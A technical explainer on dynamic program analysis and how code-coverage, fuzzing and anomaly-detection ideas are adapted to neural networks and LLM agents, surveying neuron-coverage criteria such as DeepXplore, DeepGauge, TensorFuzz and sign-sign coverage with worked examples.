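# Dynamic program analysis for neural networks and LLM-based systems: coverage, execution traces and anomaly detection

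## What does dynamic analysis see in an ordinary program, and why does it see so little in a neural network?

Dynamic program analysis runs a program and records what happens, such as which lines ran, in what order, and with what values. Static analysis instead examines the program's text and tries to establish what holds for every possible run. Ball's *The Concept of Dynamic Analysis* describes the tradeoff between them. Dynamic analysis can catch a program breaking a rule, but it cannot prove that the program never will. However, it only reports paths that actually ran, whereas static analysis may flag paths that no input can trigger.

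Programmers have long used dynamic analysis to test, debug and secure software. Researchers have tried to extend it to neural networks since 2017, the date of the earliest work in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), and more recently to programs built around a large language model. The extension is awkward because most of the standard tools follow a program's branches, and a neural network has hardly any.

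### Coverage of a four-line program

A very small program can illustrate most of the classical tools of dynamic analysis. The one used here follows an example in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for people who write or certify aircraft software.

```
if x > 1 and y == 0:
    z = z / x
if z == 2 or y > 1:
    z = z + 1
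```

The program takes three numbers and returns z. Suppose the programmer mistakenly types `or` instead of `and` in the first line. How much testing would it take to notice?

Code coverage is the share of a program's parts that a set of tests has exercised, and it depends on which parts one counts. *Statement coverage* counts statements. The single test x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs all of them but misses the slip, because both comparisons in the first line are true, so `and` and `or` give the same result. *Branch coverage*, which Hayhurst and colleagues call decision coverage, requires each `if` condition to be true in some test and false in another. Adding the test x = 1, y = 1, z = 1 achieves that but still misses the slip, because both comparisons in the first line are now false, so `and` and `or` again give the same result.

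*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) closes this gap. The tests must show that each comparison can change the outcome of its `if` while the other comparisons in that `if` stay the same. Three tests are enough for both `if`s. The middle columns below give the outcomes in the correct program.

| x, y, z | First `if` | Second `if` | Correct result | Result with the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
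| 2, 0, 4 | true and true: taken | true or false: taken | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 4 | true and false: skipped | false or true: taken | 5 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 4 | false and true: skipped | false or false: skipped | 4 | division by zero |

In the first `if`, only the comparison on y changes between the first two rows, and the outcome changes with it. Between the first and third rows, only the comparison on x changes, and the outcome changes too. Both new tests expose the mistake.

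MC/DC also requires relatively few tests. An `if` with n separate inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues give counts from five airborne systems of the 1990s, in which most logical expressions had a single condition but two had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 inputs would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC can take as few as 37 tests. The aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for its most critical class of software.

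*Path coverage* is stricter in a different way, because it counts whole routes through the program. Two `if`s in a row make four routes, and the three tests in the table cover three of them. The input x = 2, y = 0, z = 6 covers the fourth, which enters the first `if` and skips the second. Each additional independent `if` doubles the number of routes, so thirty in a row make over a billion, and complete path coverage of a large program is impractical.

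Full coverage at any of these levels does not prove that a program is correct. If the programmer forgot a necessary third `if`, full coverage of the existing two will not reveal the omission.

### Traces, fuzzers, invariants and sanitisers

An *execution trace* is a step-by-step record of one run. For the first test in the table, it consists of lines 1, 2, 3 and 4, with z going from 4 to 2 to 3. Real traces are far too long to read, so tools usually keep a summary. For example, Ball took a deliberately unreadable C program that prints "The Twelve Days of Christmas", counted how often each path through the code ran, and compared the counts with the poem. The poem is printed as 114 strings, and two paths had each run exactly 114 times. It names 66 presents other than the partridge, and two other paths had run 11 and 55 times, which add up to 66. Matches like these helped Ball work out what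 each part of the program did and rewrite it legibly.

Traces can also guide testing. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines *fuzzing* as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs, some of them malformed. Random guessing alone works poorly. If a program reaches a fault only when its input matches one particular 32-bit number, a random guess triggers the fault about once in four billion tries.

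A *coverage-guided* fuzzer does better by using the trace. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, this fuzzer records every jump from one block of code to the next, so a run through blocks A, B, C and D leaves the pairs AB, BC and CD. It alters an input slightly and runs the program again. If the run produces a new pair, or a markedly different count for an old one, the fuzzer keeps the altered input and alters it further. On the Unix program `patch`, starting from a dummy text file, this method reached 1,765 blocks of code, while blind mutation reached 228 over a comparable number of rounds. Fuzzing still misses bugs. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, the OSS-Fuzz service tests more than 1,300 open-source projects, and serious vulnerabilities persist in some that joined years ago.

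Coverage takes little account of the values that pass through the code. *Likely invariants* describe those values. An invariant is a property that holds every time a program reaches a given point, for instance that an index never exceeds the length of its array. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that records values at the start and end of each procedure, checks them against 75 kinds of property, and reports as likely invariants the properties that held in every observed run.

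Daikon's invariants are only "likely" because they may hold just for the tests that were run. On a small program that stores items in a stack, Daikon reported that no item on the stack was ever null (an empty reference). This was true only because the tests never put a null there. The value z = 4 at the start of every row in the table above is the same kind of accident. Daikon filters out some accidents by estimating how likely each pattern is to arise by chance, but this estimate cannot account for cases the tests left out. Ernst and colleagues use such invariants to find gaps in the tests. A reported invariant such as x > 0 suggests that nobody has tested zero or a negative number, even if the tests cover every path. Ernst and colleagues also cite several groups that treat a broken invariant, one that held in earlier runs and fails in a new one, as a sign of a bug.

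Some faults produce no visible symptom. A C program can write past the end of an array, corrupt adjacent memory, and keep running. *Sanitisers* are tools that insert checks into a program to report such errors when they happen. *SoK* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018) reviews one common design, in which the tool puts forbidden areas called red zones between blocks of memory and checks every access against a map of them. The tool reports a write that runs just off the end of an array into a red zone, but misses one that strays further into another legitimate block. It also checks only the current run, so it misses any bad write that the tests don't trigger.

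All of this depends on two assumptions. The first, which is close to a truism, is that faults in code cannot show up until the code runs. The second is that when a program behaves differently, it usually takes a different path. A fuzzer that collects new jumps between blocks is using them as a proxy for new behaviour, which works because the two mostly go together in hand-written software.

### A classifier with nothing to branch on

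In a neural network the second assumption fails completely. A network consists of many copies of one small calculation. A *neuron* takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

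The result a is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a large set of examples are close to the correct ones. The rules the trained network uses to tell a cat from a ship are implicit in the weights, and nobody writes them down.

*Capturing Semantic Flow of ML-based Systems* (Yoo, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) includes the code of a small image classifier. Its computation takes seven lines, which apply two layers that scan the image for local patterns, flatten the result into a list, and apply three more layers of 120, 84 and 10 neurons. The last ten activations are scores for ten classes, and the highest score determines the predicted class. The code has no `if` and no loop, so the same seven lines run in the same order whether the image shows a cat, a ship or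 static. The paper compares this with the classifier a programmer would write by hand, a chain of `if`s that compares the image's features with class A, then class B, and so on. An execution trace of the handwritten version reveals the predicted class because it shows which branch matched. The network's control flow doesn't reveal the class, because the prediction depends only on the numbers computed along the way.

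So one image gives full statement coverage and follows the only path. There are no branches or conditions for branch coverage and MC/DC to measure. A coverage-guided fuzzer would keep its first image and discard the others, since none of them can produce a new jump. Sanitisers would still catch memory errors in the underlying library, but they would not detect a misclassified image. Methods that examine values, as Daikon does, still have the most to analyse.

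*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares line coverage of the Python code with a new measure, *neuron coverage*, which is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The comparison used fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks, and gave each network ten randomly chosen test inputs. For this experiment, the threshold was 0.75, after rescaling activations to run from 0 to 1 where layers differed in range.

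| Task | Line coverage | Neuron coverage (range over three networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7–33.1% |
| General photographs | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| Malware in PDF files | 100% | 17.3–19.8% |
| Malware in Android apps | 100% | 10–28.6% |

For most of the networks a single input already brought line coverage to 100%, with neuron coverage still under 10%.

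This is decisive against line coverage, which reaches its maximum before testing has properly begun. It is a much weaker argument for neuron coverage, although Pei and colleagues present it as one, because a low score does not make a measure informative. Raising the threshold would lower the score further, and a count of anything rare would also have been low. The case for neuron coverage depends on evidence that neurons track behaviour, and Pei and colleagues supply some. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, about 84 were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. The activations therefore reflect a difference between inputs that the control flow does not.

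In one reported failure, a self-driving car's neural network correctly turned left on a picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The line-by-line traces of the two runs would be identical.

### An agent as one loop

A *language model* is a neural network that takes text, split into fragments called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Ordinary code around the network picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The same code runs whether the answer is correct or a confident fabrication, and only the number of loop iterations varies.

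An *LLM agent* is a program that calls a language model in a loop and lets it choose tools or actions. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) adds that agents act on behalf of users, often through outside services. Yoo and colleagues use the example of AutoFL, an agent that looks for the cause of a failing software test. The model can call four functions, which list the classes (large units of code) that the failing test ran, list the methods inside a class, fetch a method's source code, and fetch a method's comments. AutoFL tends to begin with the classes, move on to methods and end with individual snippets, much as a human programmer might. None of this appears in the control flow, which only alternates between the model and the function calls, whether the run finds the bug or settles on the wrong method.

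*AgentExecutor* (2026) still uses the bare loop, building its agents on a minimal framework that alternates between thinking and acting with a command-line tool. Many agents have more code around them, though. The *harness*, the ordinary code that handles prompts, context and tools, can contain `if`s whose outcome depends on what the model wrote. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how well existing tests cover such branches and found that coverage was worst for the conditions that control how agents are orchestrated. Of 98 such conditions, tests fully covered 14 and left 62 entirely uncovered.

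Classical coverage is therefore still useful for testing agents, and existing tests leave much of the harness uncovered. But even full coverage of the harness would include only the decisions that somebody wrote as branches, which excludes AutoFL's choice of which method to inspect next.

### Strange inputs and strange runs

If the path no longer separates one behaviour from another, a tester might look for unusual inputs instead, but this is different from looking for unusual executions. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is unlike the inputs generated by the process behind the training or reference data, such as an X-ray given to a network trained only on images of animals and vehicles. An *abnormal execution* is a run whose internal trace differs markedly from the traces of reference runs, whether or not its output is wrong.

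The four-line program shows that an input's resemblance to earlier tests doesn't determine whether it follows a path they covered. The input x = 5000, y = 300, z = 4 looks nothing like the three tests in the program's table, yet it follows the same path as the second test. The input x = 2, y = 0, z = 6 is nearly identical to the first test, but it takes the one path that none of the three took.

Yoo and colleagues argue that dynamic analysis can carry over to networks and agents if a record of internal states, such as a layer's activations or an agent's successive function calls, replaces the record of executed lines. Researchers could use this new kind of trace to measure coverage, meaning how much of a system's behaviour a set of tests has exercised, and to flag runs that look unlike earlier ones, as programmers already do with broken invariants. Traces, coverage and anomaly detection all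 need something to replace the branch, and a network has no obvious equivalent. In the experiment by Pei and colleagues, a neuron at 0.76 counts as covered and a neuron at 0.74 does not, though nothing in the network itself corresponds to that threshold.

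## How was code coverage redefined for neurons?

A coverage criterion names the units that testing should reach, such as statements or branches, and gives a rule for when a test has reached one. With U for the set of units and T for the set of tests, the score is a ratio:

$$\text{Cov}(T)=\frac{|\{u\in U:\ \text{some } x\in T \text{ covers } u\}|}{|U|}$$

From 2017 onwards, researchers mostly kept this ratio but changed the units they counted. They started with neurons, then moved to ranges of a neuron's activation values, groups of neurons in a layer, pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, and paths through the whole network.

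A layer of four ReLU neurons is enough to show how much these choices affect the score. Suppose two test inputs, A and B, produce these activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Input B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

### One neuron at a time

Pei and colleagues modelled neuron coverage on statement coverage. With N for the set of neurons, φ(x, n) for neuron n's activation on input x, and t for the threshold, the score is:

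$$\text{NCov}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ \varphi(x,n)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

At a threshold of 0.25, A and B cover neurons 1, 2 and 4, for 75% coverage. At 0.5, they cover only neurons 1 and 2, for 50%. Neuron 3 stays uncovered at both thresholds, like a line of code that no test has run.

Real networks are just as sensitive to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in Pei and colleagues' three classifiers. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, cite a result in which just 25 random digit images covered close to 100% of a classifier's neurons when any positive activation counted.

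Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with the range that each neuron had shown in training. They ran the training data through the network, recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activation, and cut the range between them into k equal bins. *k-multisection neuron coverage* is the share of bins that the tests reach. Writing S for a bin:

$$\text{KMNCov}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{S_i^n:\ \exists x\in T,\ \varphi(x,n)\in S_i^n\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

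Suppose each of the four neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and k is 4. Neuron 1 reaches the top bin on A and the bottom bin on B. Neuron 2 reaches the bottom bin on A and the third on B. Neuron 3 stays in the bottom bin on both, and neuron 4's two values fall in the same bin. Together, A and B cover 6 of the 16 bins. This resembles the ordinary practice of dividing a variable's range into intervals and testing a value from each. The measure gives little information about any one test, though, because a test can reach only one bin per neuron. Almost all single tests therefore get the same score, as *DeepGini* (2019) points out.

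Two more criteria from *DeepGauge* count activations outside the training range. *Neuron boundary coverage* gives each neuron two units, one above its highest training value and one below its lowest. *Strong neuron activation coverage* keeps only the upper one:

$$\text{NBCov}(T)=\frac{|\text{Upper}|+|\text{Lower}|}{2|N|}\qquad \text{SNACov}(T)=\frac{|\text{Upper}|}{|N|}$$

Here Upper is the set of neurons that at least one test has pushed above their upper limit, and Lower is the set that at least one test has pushed below their lower limit. Tests A and B score zero on both criteria. If neuron 1 had never exceeded 0.8 in training, its 0.9 on A would bring the scores to 1/8 and 1/4. The closest equivalent in ordinary dynamic analysis is a count of violated invariants, with each neuron's recorded range as the invariant. Often, no test can push a neuron past one of its two limits. For example,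 a ReLU neuron that fell to zero in training can never go lower, so a layer of such neurons cannot score above 50% on boundary coverage.

*Top-k neuron coverage* ignores the size of an activation and looks at its rank. A neuron is covered if it is among the k most active in its layer on some test:

$$\text{TKNCov}(T,k)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{i}\text{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

Neuron 1 is the most active in the layer on A and neuron 2 is the most active on B, so top-1 coverage is 2/4. For k = 2, neuron 4 also counts, which raises coverage to 3/4. Top-k coverage has no close counterpart in ordinary code, but a variant does. A *top-k neuron pattern* lists the k most active neurons of every layer, so each test produces exactly one pattern, much as each run of a program follows one path. The criterion counts the distinct patterns that the tests produce, out of an enormous number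 of possible ones.

Ma and colleagues tested all the criteria on five image classifiers. They compared each original test set with a version that also contained *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly so that a network misreads them. On LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, adding images from one type of attack raised k-multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% (with 10,000 bins), strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%, and the number of top-1 patterns from 787 to 1,395. They took the increases as a sign that higher coverage might mean a better chance of finding defects, which later experiments tested directly. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the enlarged sets had twice as many images, and 10,000 extra ordinary images would probably have produced some of the increase too. On ResNet-50, a much larger network, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns even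 at k = 1, so the pattern count measured little beyond the number of images.

### Groups and pairs of neurons

All the criteria above except patterns treat each neuron separately. Testers of configurable software have long worried about interactions, since most faults there involve only a few settings at once. Instead of trying every combination of all settings, they try every combination of any two, or any three. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, applied this to the neurons of a layer, calling a neuron on if its activation is above zero and off otherwise. A group of t neurons has 2ᵗ on/off combinations. With Θ for the set of groups and c(T, θ) for the number of combinations that the tests produce in group θ, *t-way dense coverage* is

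$$\text{Dense}(T,t)=\frac{\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}c(T,\theta)}{2^t\,|\Theta|}$$

*Sparse coverage* is stricter and counts only the groups of t neurons in which the tests produced all 2ᵗ combinations. Four neurons form six pairs with four combinations each, for a total of 24. Tests A and B both give the pattern on, on, off, on, so they cover only one combination per pair. Dense coverage is therefore 6/24, and sparse coverage is zero because no pair has all four combinations.

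To test the idea, the researchers took 1,000 correctly classified digits and made 10,000 small random alterations to each. For 266 of the digits, at least one of two networks misclassified an altered version. The researchers set those digits aside, sampled 50 of the rest, and generated new alterations aimed at uncovered combinations. About 10% of the new tests were adversarial, compared with none of the random ones. The zero for random testing was expected, since the sample included only digits for which random testing had already found no misclassifications. The tool also used a solver that looked for the smallest change to the image, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the result came from the solver and how much from the coverage targets.

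Sun, Huang and colleagues looked for interactions between layers instead. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, built their criteria on MC/DC, which checks that each comparison can change the outcome of its `if` on its own. A neuron in one layer takes the place of the comparison (the condition), and a neuron in the next layer takes the place of the outcome (the decision). The unit is the pair, and covering it takes two inputs. In *sign-sign coverage*, inputs x₁ and x₂ cover the pair (i, j) if

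- neuron i switches between on and off,
- no other neuron in i's layer switches, and
- neuron j in the next layer switches.

Suppose the four-neuron layer feeds a neuron in the next layer that computes max(0, a₁ − a₂). This neuron's sum is 0.8 on A and −0.4 on B, so it switches off. But none of the four neurons switches between A and B (assuming that neuron 3's sum is negative both times), so the two inputs cover no pair. A third input that gives activations (0, 0.1, 0, 0.3) would, together with A, cover the pair made up of neuron 1 and the new neuron, because neuron 1 is the only one of the four that switches and the new neuron's sum falls to −0.1.

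Three variants cover cases like A and B, where an important change happens without the required switches. They use a *value function*, a rule the tester chooses for what counts as a large change. *Value-sign coverage* requires the condition to change a lot without any switch in its layer, and the decision to switch. If a change of 0.4 counts as large, A and B cover two pairs, because neurons 1 and 2 change by 0.7 and 0.5. *Sign-value coverage* requires the condition to switch and the decision to change a lot without switching. *Value-value coverage* requires both to change a lot without switching.

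Sign-sign coverage isolates a single neuron less strictly than MC/DC isolates a single condition. A condition in code is only true or false, so holding the others fixed isolates the one that changes. In sign-sign coverage, the other neurons must each stay on or off, but their values can change. In the worked example in Sun and colleagues' paper, the condition neuron falls from 0.4 to 0 and the decision neuron's sum falls from 0.8 to −14, so the pair is covered. But a second neuron in the condition neuron's layer rises from 0 to 2, and its weight of −7 accounts for the whole −14. If only the condition neuron had changed, the sum would have stopped at 0 and the decision neuron wouldn't have switched.

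Sun and colleagues generated tests that reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage on ten small digit classifiers. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs exposed adversarial examples.

### Paths and sequences

Guo and colleagues attribute the direct translation of path coverage to DeepPath, a 2019 method. It treats a sequence of neurons, one from each of several successive layers, as a path and measures which on/off combinations of those neurons the tests produce. The number of paths grows as quickly as it does in code. Three layers of 120, 84 and 10 neurons, the sizes in Yoo and colleagues' small image classifier, contain 100,800 paths, each with eight possible on/off combinations.

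*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) counts only the neurons that matter to a decision. The method passes the predicted class's score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form the input's *critical decision path*. The method extracts a path for every training example, clusters similar paths within each class, and merges each cluster into one abstract path. A test adds to *structure-based* coverage if its critical neurons differ from those already covered, and to *activation-based* coverage if the neurons are similar but their values differ. Xie and colleagues compare these with control flow and data flow in a program.

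Blanking out the neurons on an input's critical path changed the prediction in 98.9% of cases on average, which is good evidence that these paths matter to the network's decisions. This does not yet show that covering more paths finds more faults, although the coverage measure could reportedly distinguish between test sets of equal size containing different numbers of natural errors.

A *recurrent network* needs a different unit of coverage. It reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next. In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues suggested unrolling the steps into layers and applying the ordinary coverage criteria. Guo and colleagues objected that this loses the network's recursive behaviour, because an unrolled layer, unlike a normal one, has no fixed role.

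According to Guo and colleagues, DeepStellar (2019) adapts the idea of a state machine. It compresses the hidden states, divides the compressed space into *abstract states*, and records which states and transitions occur in training. *Basic state coverage* and *basic transition coverage* measure the share of these states and transitions that the tests revisit, while a boundary criterion covers states that training never reached. Suppose A and B are successive hidden states, and we skip the compression and convert each number to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0.5. The network then moves from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). If training visited eight states and made twenty different transitions, including these, the tests would cover 2/8 of the states and 1/20 of the transitions.

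Two tools from 2022 measure coverage closer to the level of single neurons. TESTRNN checks whether the internal gates of a common type of recurrent network exceed their training limits and how sharply they change between steps. RNN-Test counts the hidden units that reach their maximum and splits the range of the network's memory cells into intervals.

### Generating tests to raise coverage

Neuron coverage can guide a search for test inputs, just as branch coverage guides an ordinary fuzzer. Because a network's outputs change smoothly with its inputs, the search can also calculate which way to change an input instead of guessing.

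DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, does this with several networks trained for the same task. If two of them classify the same image differently, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image. (An error that all the networks share goes unnoticed.) The search runs as follows:

1. Take a seed image x that all the networks assign to the same class c.
2. Pick one network j at random to be the dissenter.
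3. Pick a neuron n that no test has yet activated.
4. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the *joint objective*:

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2f_n(x)$$

5. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises the objective, and repeat from step 3 until the networks disagree. Then save the image, update the list of covered neurons and move to the next seed.

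Here F(x)[c] is the probability that a network gives to class c, and f is the activation of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks predicting class c, the second pushes network j away from that prediction, and the third pushes the new neuron n to activate. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. A ReLU neuron stuck at zero doesn't respond to small changes, so the third term gives no direction until the other terms have moved the image. DeepXplore also restricts the changes to plausible ones, such as brightening or darkening a photograph or adding small black patches like dirt on a lens.

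Starting from 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused disagreement, taking about a second for each on average. Its tests covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random test images. To test the contribution of the coverage term, Pei and colleagues ran the search on digits three times with it and three times without it. Including the term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in one run. They reported a gain in diversity, from 237.9 to 283.3 in that run, but they measured diversity as the average distance of the new images from their seed. A search that simply altered the pixels more would score higher on this measure without finding more varied faults.

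TensorFuzz uses no gradients and needs only one network. Odena and Goodfellow kept the loop of an ordinary fuzzer and changed only the test for new coverage. The tool picks an input from its collection, favouring recent additions, alters it at random, and runs the network on the result. It then records the activations of a chosen layer, often the last or the one before it, and finds the nearest activation vector it has already stored. If the distance between the two is greater than a limit L, the altered input joins the collection. A separate check detects faults, such as a calculation that produces an invalid number.

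The distance limit is necessary because almost every input produces a slightly different vector, and a fuzzer that kept all of them would have no guidance. The vectors for A and B lie about 0.87 apart:

$$\sqrt{(0.9-0.2)^2+(0.1-0.6)^2+(0-0)^2+(0.3-0.4)^2}=\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87$$

If A is already in the collection, TensorFuzz keeps B when L = 0.5 and discards it when L = 1. TensorFuzz does not fix the coverage units in advance, so it cannot express coverage as a percentage of a total.

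Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search on three problems. In a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation, TensorFuzz found an invalid number in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. They then stored a classifier's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, but TensorFuzz found disagreements near 70% of the images it started from, and random search found no new ones. They also gave both methods 24 hours to make a small language model produce ten forbidden words. TensorFuzz obtained six and random search one. These comparisons are better than those for the other tools because both methods made the same kind of random changes and differed mainly in whether coverage guided them. However, the faults were rather artificial and the networks were small.

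### Which criteria imply others, and what they cost

Sun and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if full coverage under the stronger one guarantees full coverage under the weaker. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, because each decision neuron must switch between two inputs and is therefore on for one of them. Full k-multisection coverage with at least two bins guarantees the same if every neuron rose above zero in training, because the top bin then lies above zero. Full boundary coverage, where possible, includes full strong activation coverage by definition. A test set that produced every achievable on/off pattern of the whole network would also cover every sign-sign pair that inputs can cover, but such a set is far too large to build.

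Sun and colleagues also prove that their value-based variants can imply k-multisection, boundary and top-k coverage, given a suitable value function. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they build the older criterion into the value function. Neither k-multisection nor boundary coverage implies the other, since k-multisection coverage counts values inside the training range and boundary coverage counts values outside it.

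None of this applies to partial scores, which testers nearly always get. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured several coverage criteria on the same networks, using their standard test sets of 10,000 images. The networks were LeNet-1 and LeNet-5, which classify digits, and ResNet20, which classifies small photographs.

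| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 67.1% | 14.0% |
| k-multisection, 10 bins | 95.0% | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| k-multisection, 1,000 bins | 60.2% | 59.1% | 71.2% |
| Strong activation | 0.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Sign-sign | 5.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% |

LeNet-5 has the lowest coverage of the three at a threshold of 0 and the highest at 0.75. Scores for the same design can also differ between studies. *DeepGauge* reported 38.5% strong activation coverage for LeNet-1 on the same test images, compared with 0.9% here. Different trained weights or software could explain the gap, but the gap makes a coverage percentage hard to interpret on its own.

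Every criterion requires running the network on each test. The remaining computation depends on the number of units and on what the tool compares.

| Criterion | Number of units | Needs training data first | Extra work per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | one per neuron | no | one comparison per neuron |
| k-multisection | k per neuron | yes | one bin lookup per neuron |
| Boundary | two per neuron | yes | two comparisons per neuron |
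| Top-k | one per neuron | no | ranking the neurons in each layer |
| t-way combinations | 2ᵗ per group of t neurons | no | one lookup per group |
| Sign-sign | one per pair of neurons in adjacent layers | no | comparison with every other test |
| Critical paths | depends on the clusters | yes | a backward pass to find the path |
| TensorFuzz distance | not fixed | no | a search for the nearest stored vector |

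Memory is the main burden for k-multisection coverage. ResNet-50 has 94,059 neurons, so using 10,000 bins for each makes about 940 million units. For sign-sign coverage, the burden is the number of comparisons, since 10,000 tests form nearly 50 million pairs. Generating a test for a chosen pair of neurons takes even more computation. A ReLU network's calculation is linear once its on/off pattern is fixed, so Sun and colleagues could use a standard solver to find the nearest input that produces the required switches. Each call took half a second to a second on networks of a few hundred neurons. To save time, they tried keeping only the ten strongest incoming connections of each decision neuron, which gave similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples. For networks with millions of neurons, they replaced the solver with a gradient search, which is faster but may miss a suitable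 input that exists.

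## Why is coverage hard to define over continuous activations?

A program's source code defines a fixed set of branches to cover, and each branch has either run or not. A layer of neurons instead produces a point in a continuous space with no marked boundaries between behaviours. This causes several separate problems, and solving one often does not help with the others.

### No natural denominator

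k-multisection coverage shows how much freedom this leaves the tester. Each test falls into at most one of a neuron's k bins, so 10,000 tests can never cover more than 1% of a million bins. With a single bin per neuron, one ordinary image can score 100%. Choosing k therefore goes a long way towards choosing the score.

A change of setting can reverse which of two test sets gets the higher coverage, so testers can't rely on coverage to tell which set is better. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports such a reversal for an image classifier called MobileNet. It compares an ordinary, varied test set with one ten times as large that contains only noisy copies of 100 photographs. Much like TensorFuzz, the paper's method starts a new cluster whenever an activation vector lies further than a set limit from the existing clusters. The table gives the number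 of clusters that each test set added to those from the training data.

| Distance limit | Varied photographs | Noisy copies of 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 43,613 |
| 2,000 | 4,946 | 12,466 |
| 5,000 | 4,943 | 531 |

The noisy copies look almost nine times as thorough as the varied photographs at the lowest limit, but about one-ninth as thorough at the highest.

A badly chosen setting can also let coverage reach its maximum before testing begins. At a threshold of 0.2, the training images alone covered every neuron of another classifier, ResNet, so no later test could raise the score.

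One response is to measure coverage without percentages. Neither TensorFuzz nor Yuan and colleagues' criterion has a maximum score. Testers can use such scores to compare two test sets on the same network, but not to tell whether testing is complete.

### Too many combinations

Neurons act jointly, so a tester might want to cover every on/off pattern of a layer. A layer of 100 ReLU neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.

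Many of these patterns may also be impossible. If the layer receives only two numbers as input, each neuron is on to one side of a straight line in the plane of inputs and off on the other. The lines for a hundred neurons cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so at most that many patterns are achievable. With hundreds of inputs, as in an image, this bound no longer helps, and nobody knows how many achievable patterns there are to divide by when calculating coverage.

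The usual solution is to cover the on/off combinations within small groups of neurons, as t-way coverage does. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs with 19,800 combinations in total, which is manageable, while groups of three have about 1.3 million. Tests that cover every pair and triple can still miss a fault that depends on four neurons at once.

Counting the distinct patterns that appear, while ignoring how many are possible, has the same problem as top-k patterns because nearly every image produces its own pattern. Yuan and colleagues found this even when the images were 100,000 noisy copies of only 100 small photographs.

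Even fewer coverage criteria are practical for larger networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) studied coverage on *transformers*, the kind of network behind most current language models. They considered only criteria whose running time is polynomial in network size, which excludes any that enumerate patterns.

### Neurons that move together

Even a manageable count of separate neurons can mislead, because neurons in a layer often rise and fall together. Yuan and colleagues compare this to statements inside the same `if`, which always run together. They drew up eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

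1. It uses each neuron's continuous output and does not reduce it to on or off.
2. It captures correlations between neurons.
3. It describes how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed.
4. It responds to density, so a test in a sparsely populated region counts even if every neuron stays within its usual range.
5. It can build on what the training data show.
6. It runs as matrix operations, which made existing criteria over 100 times faster than loops did.
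7. It takes little work to update when a new test arrives.
8. It needs no thresholds or other settings from the tester.

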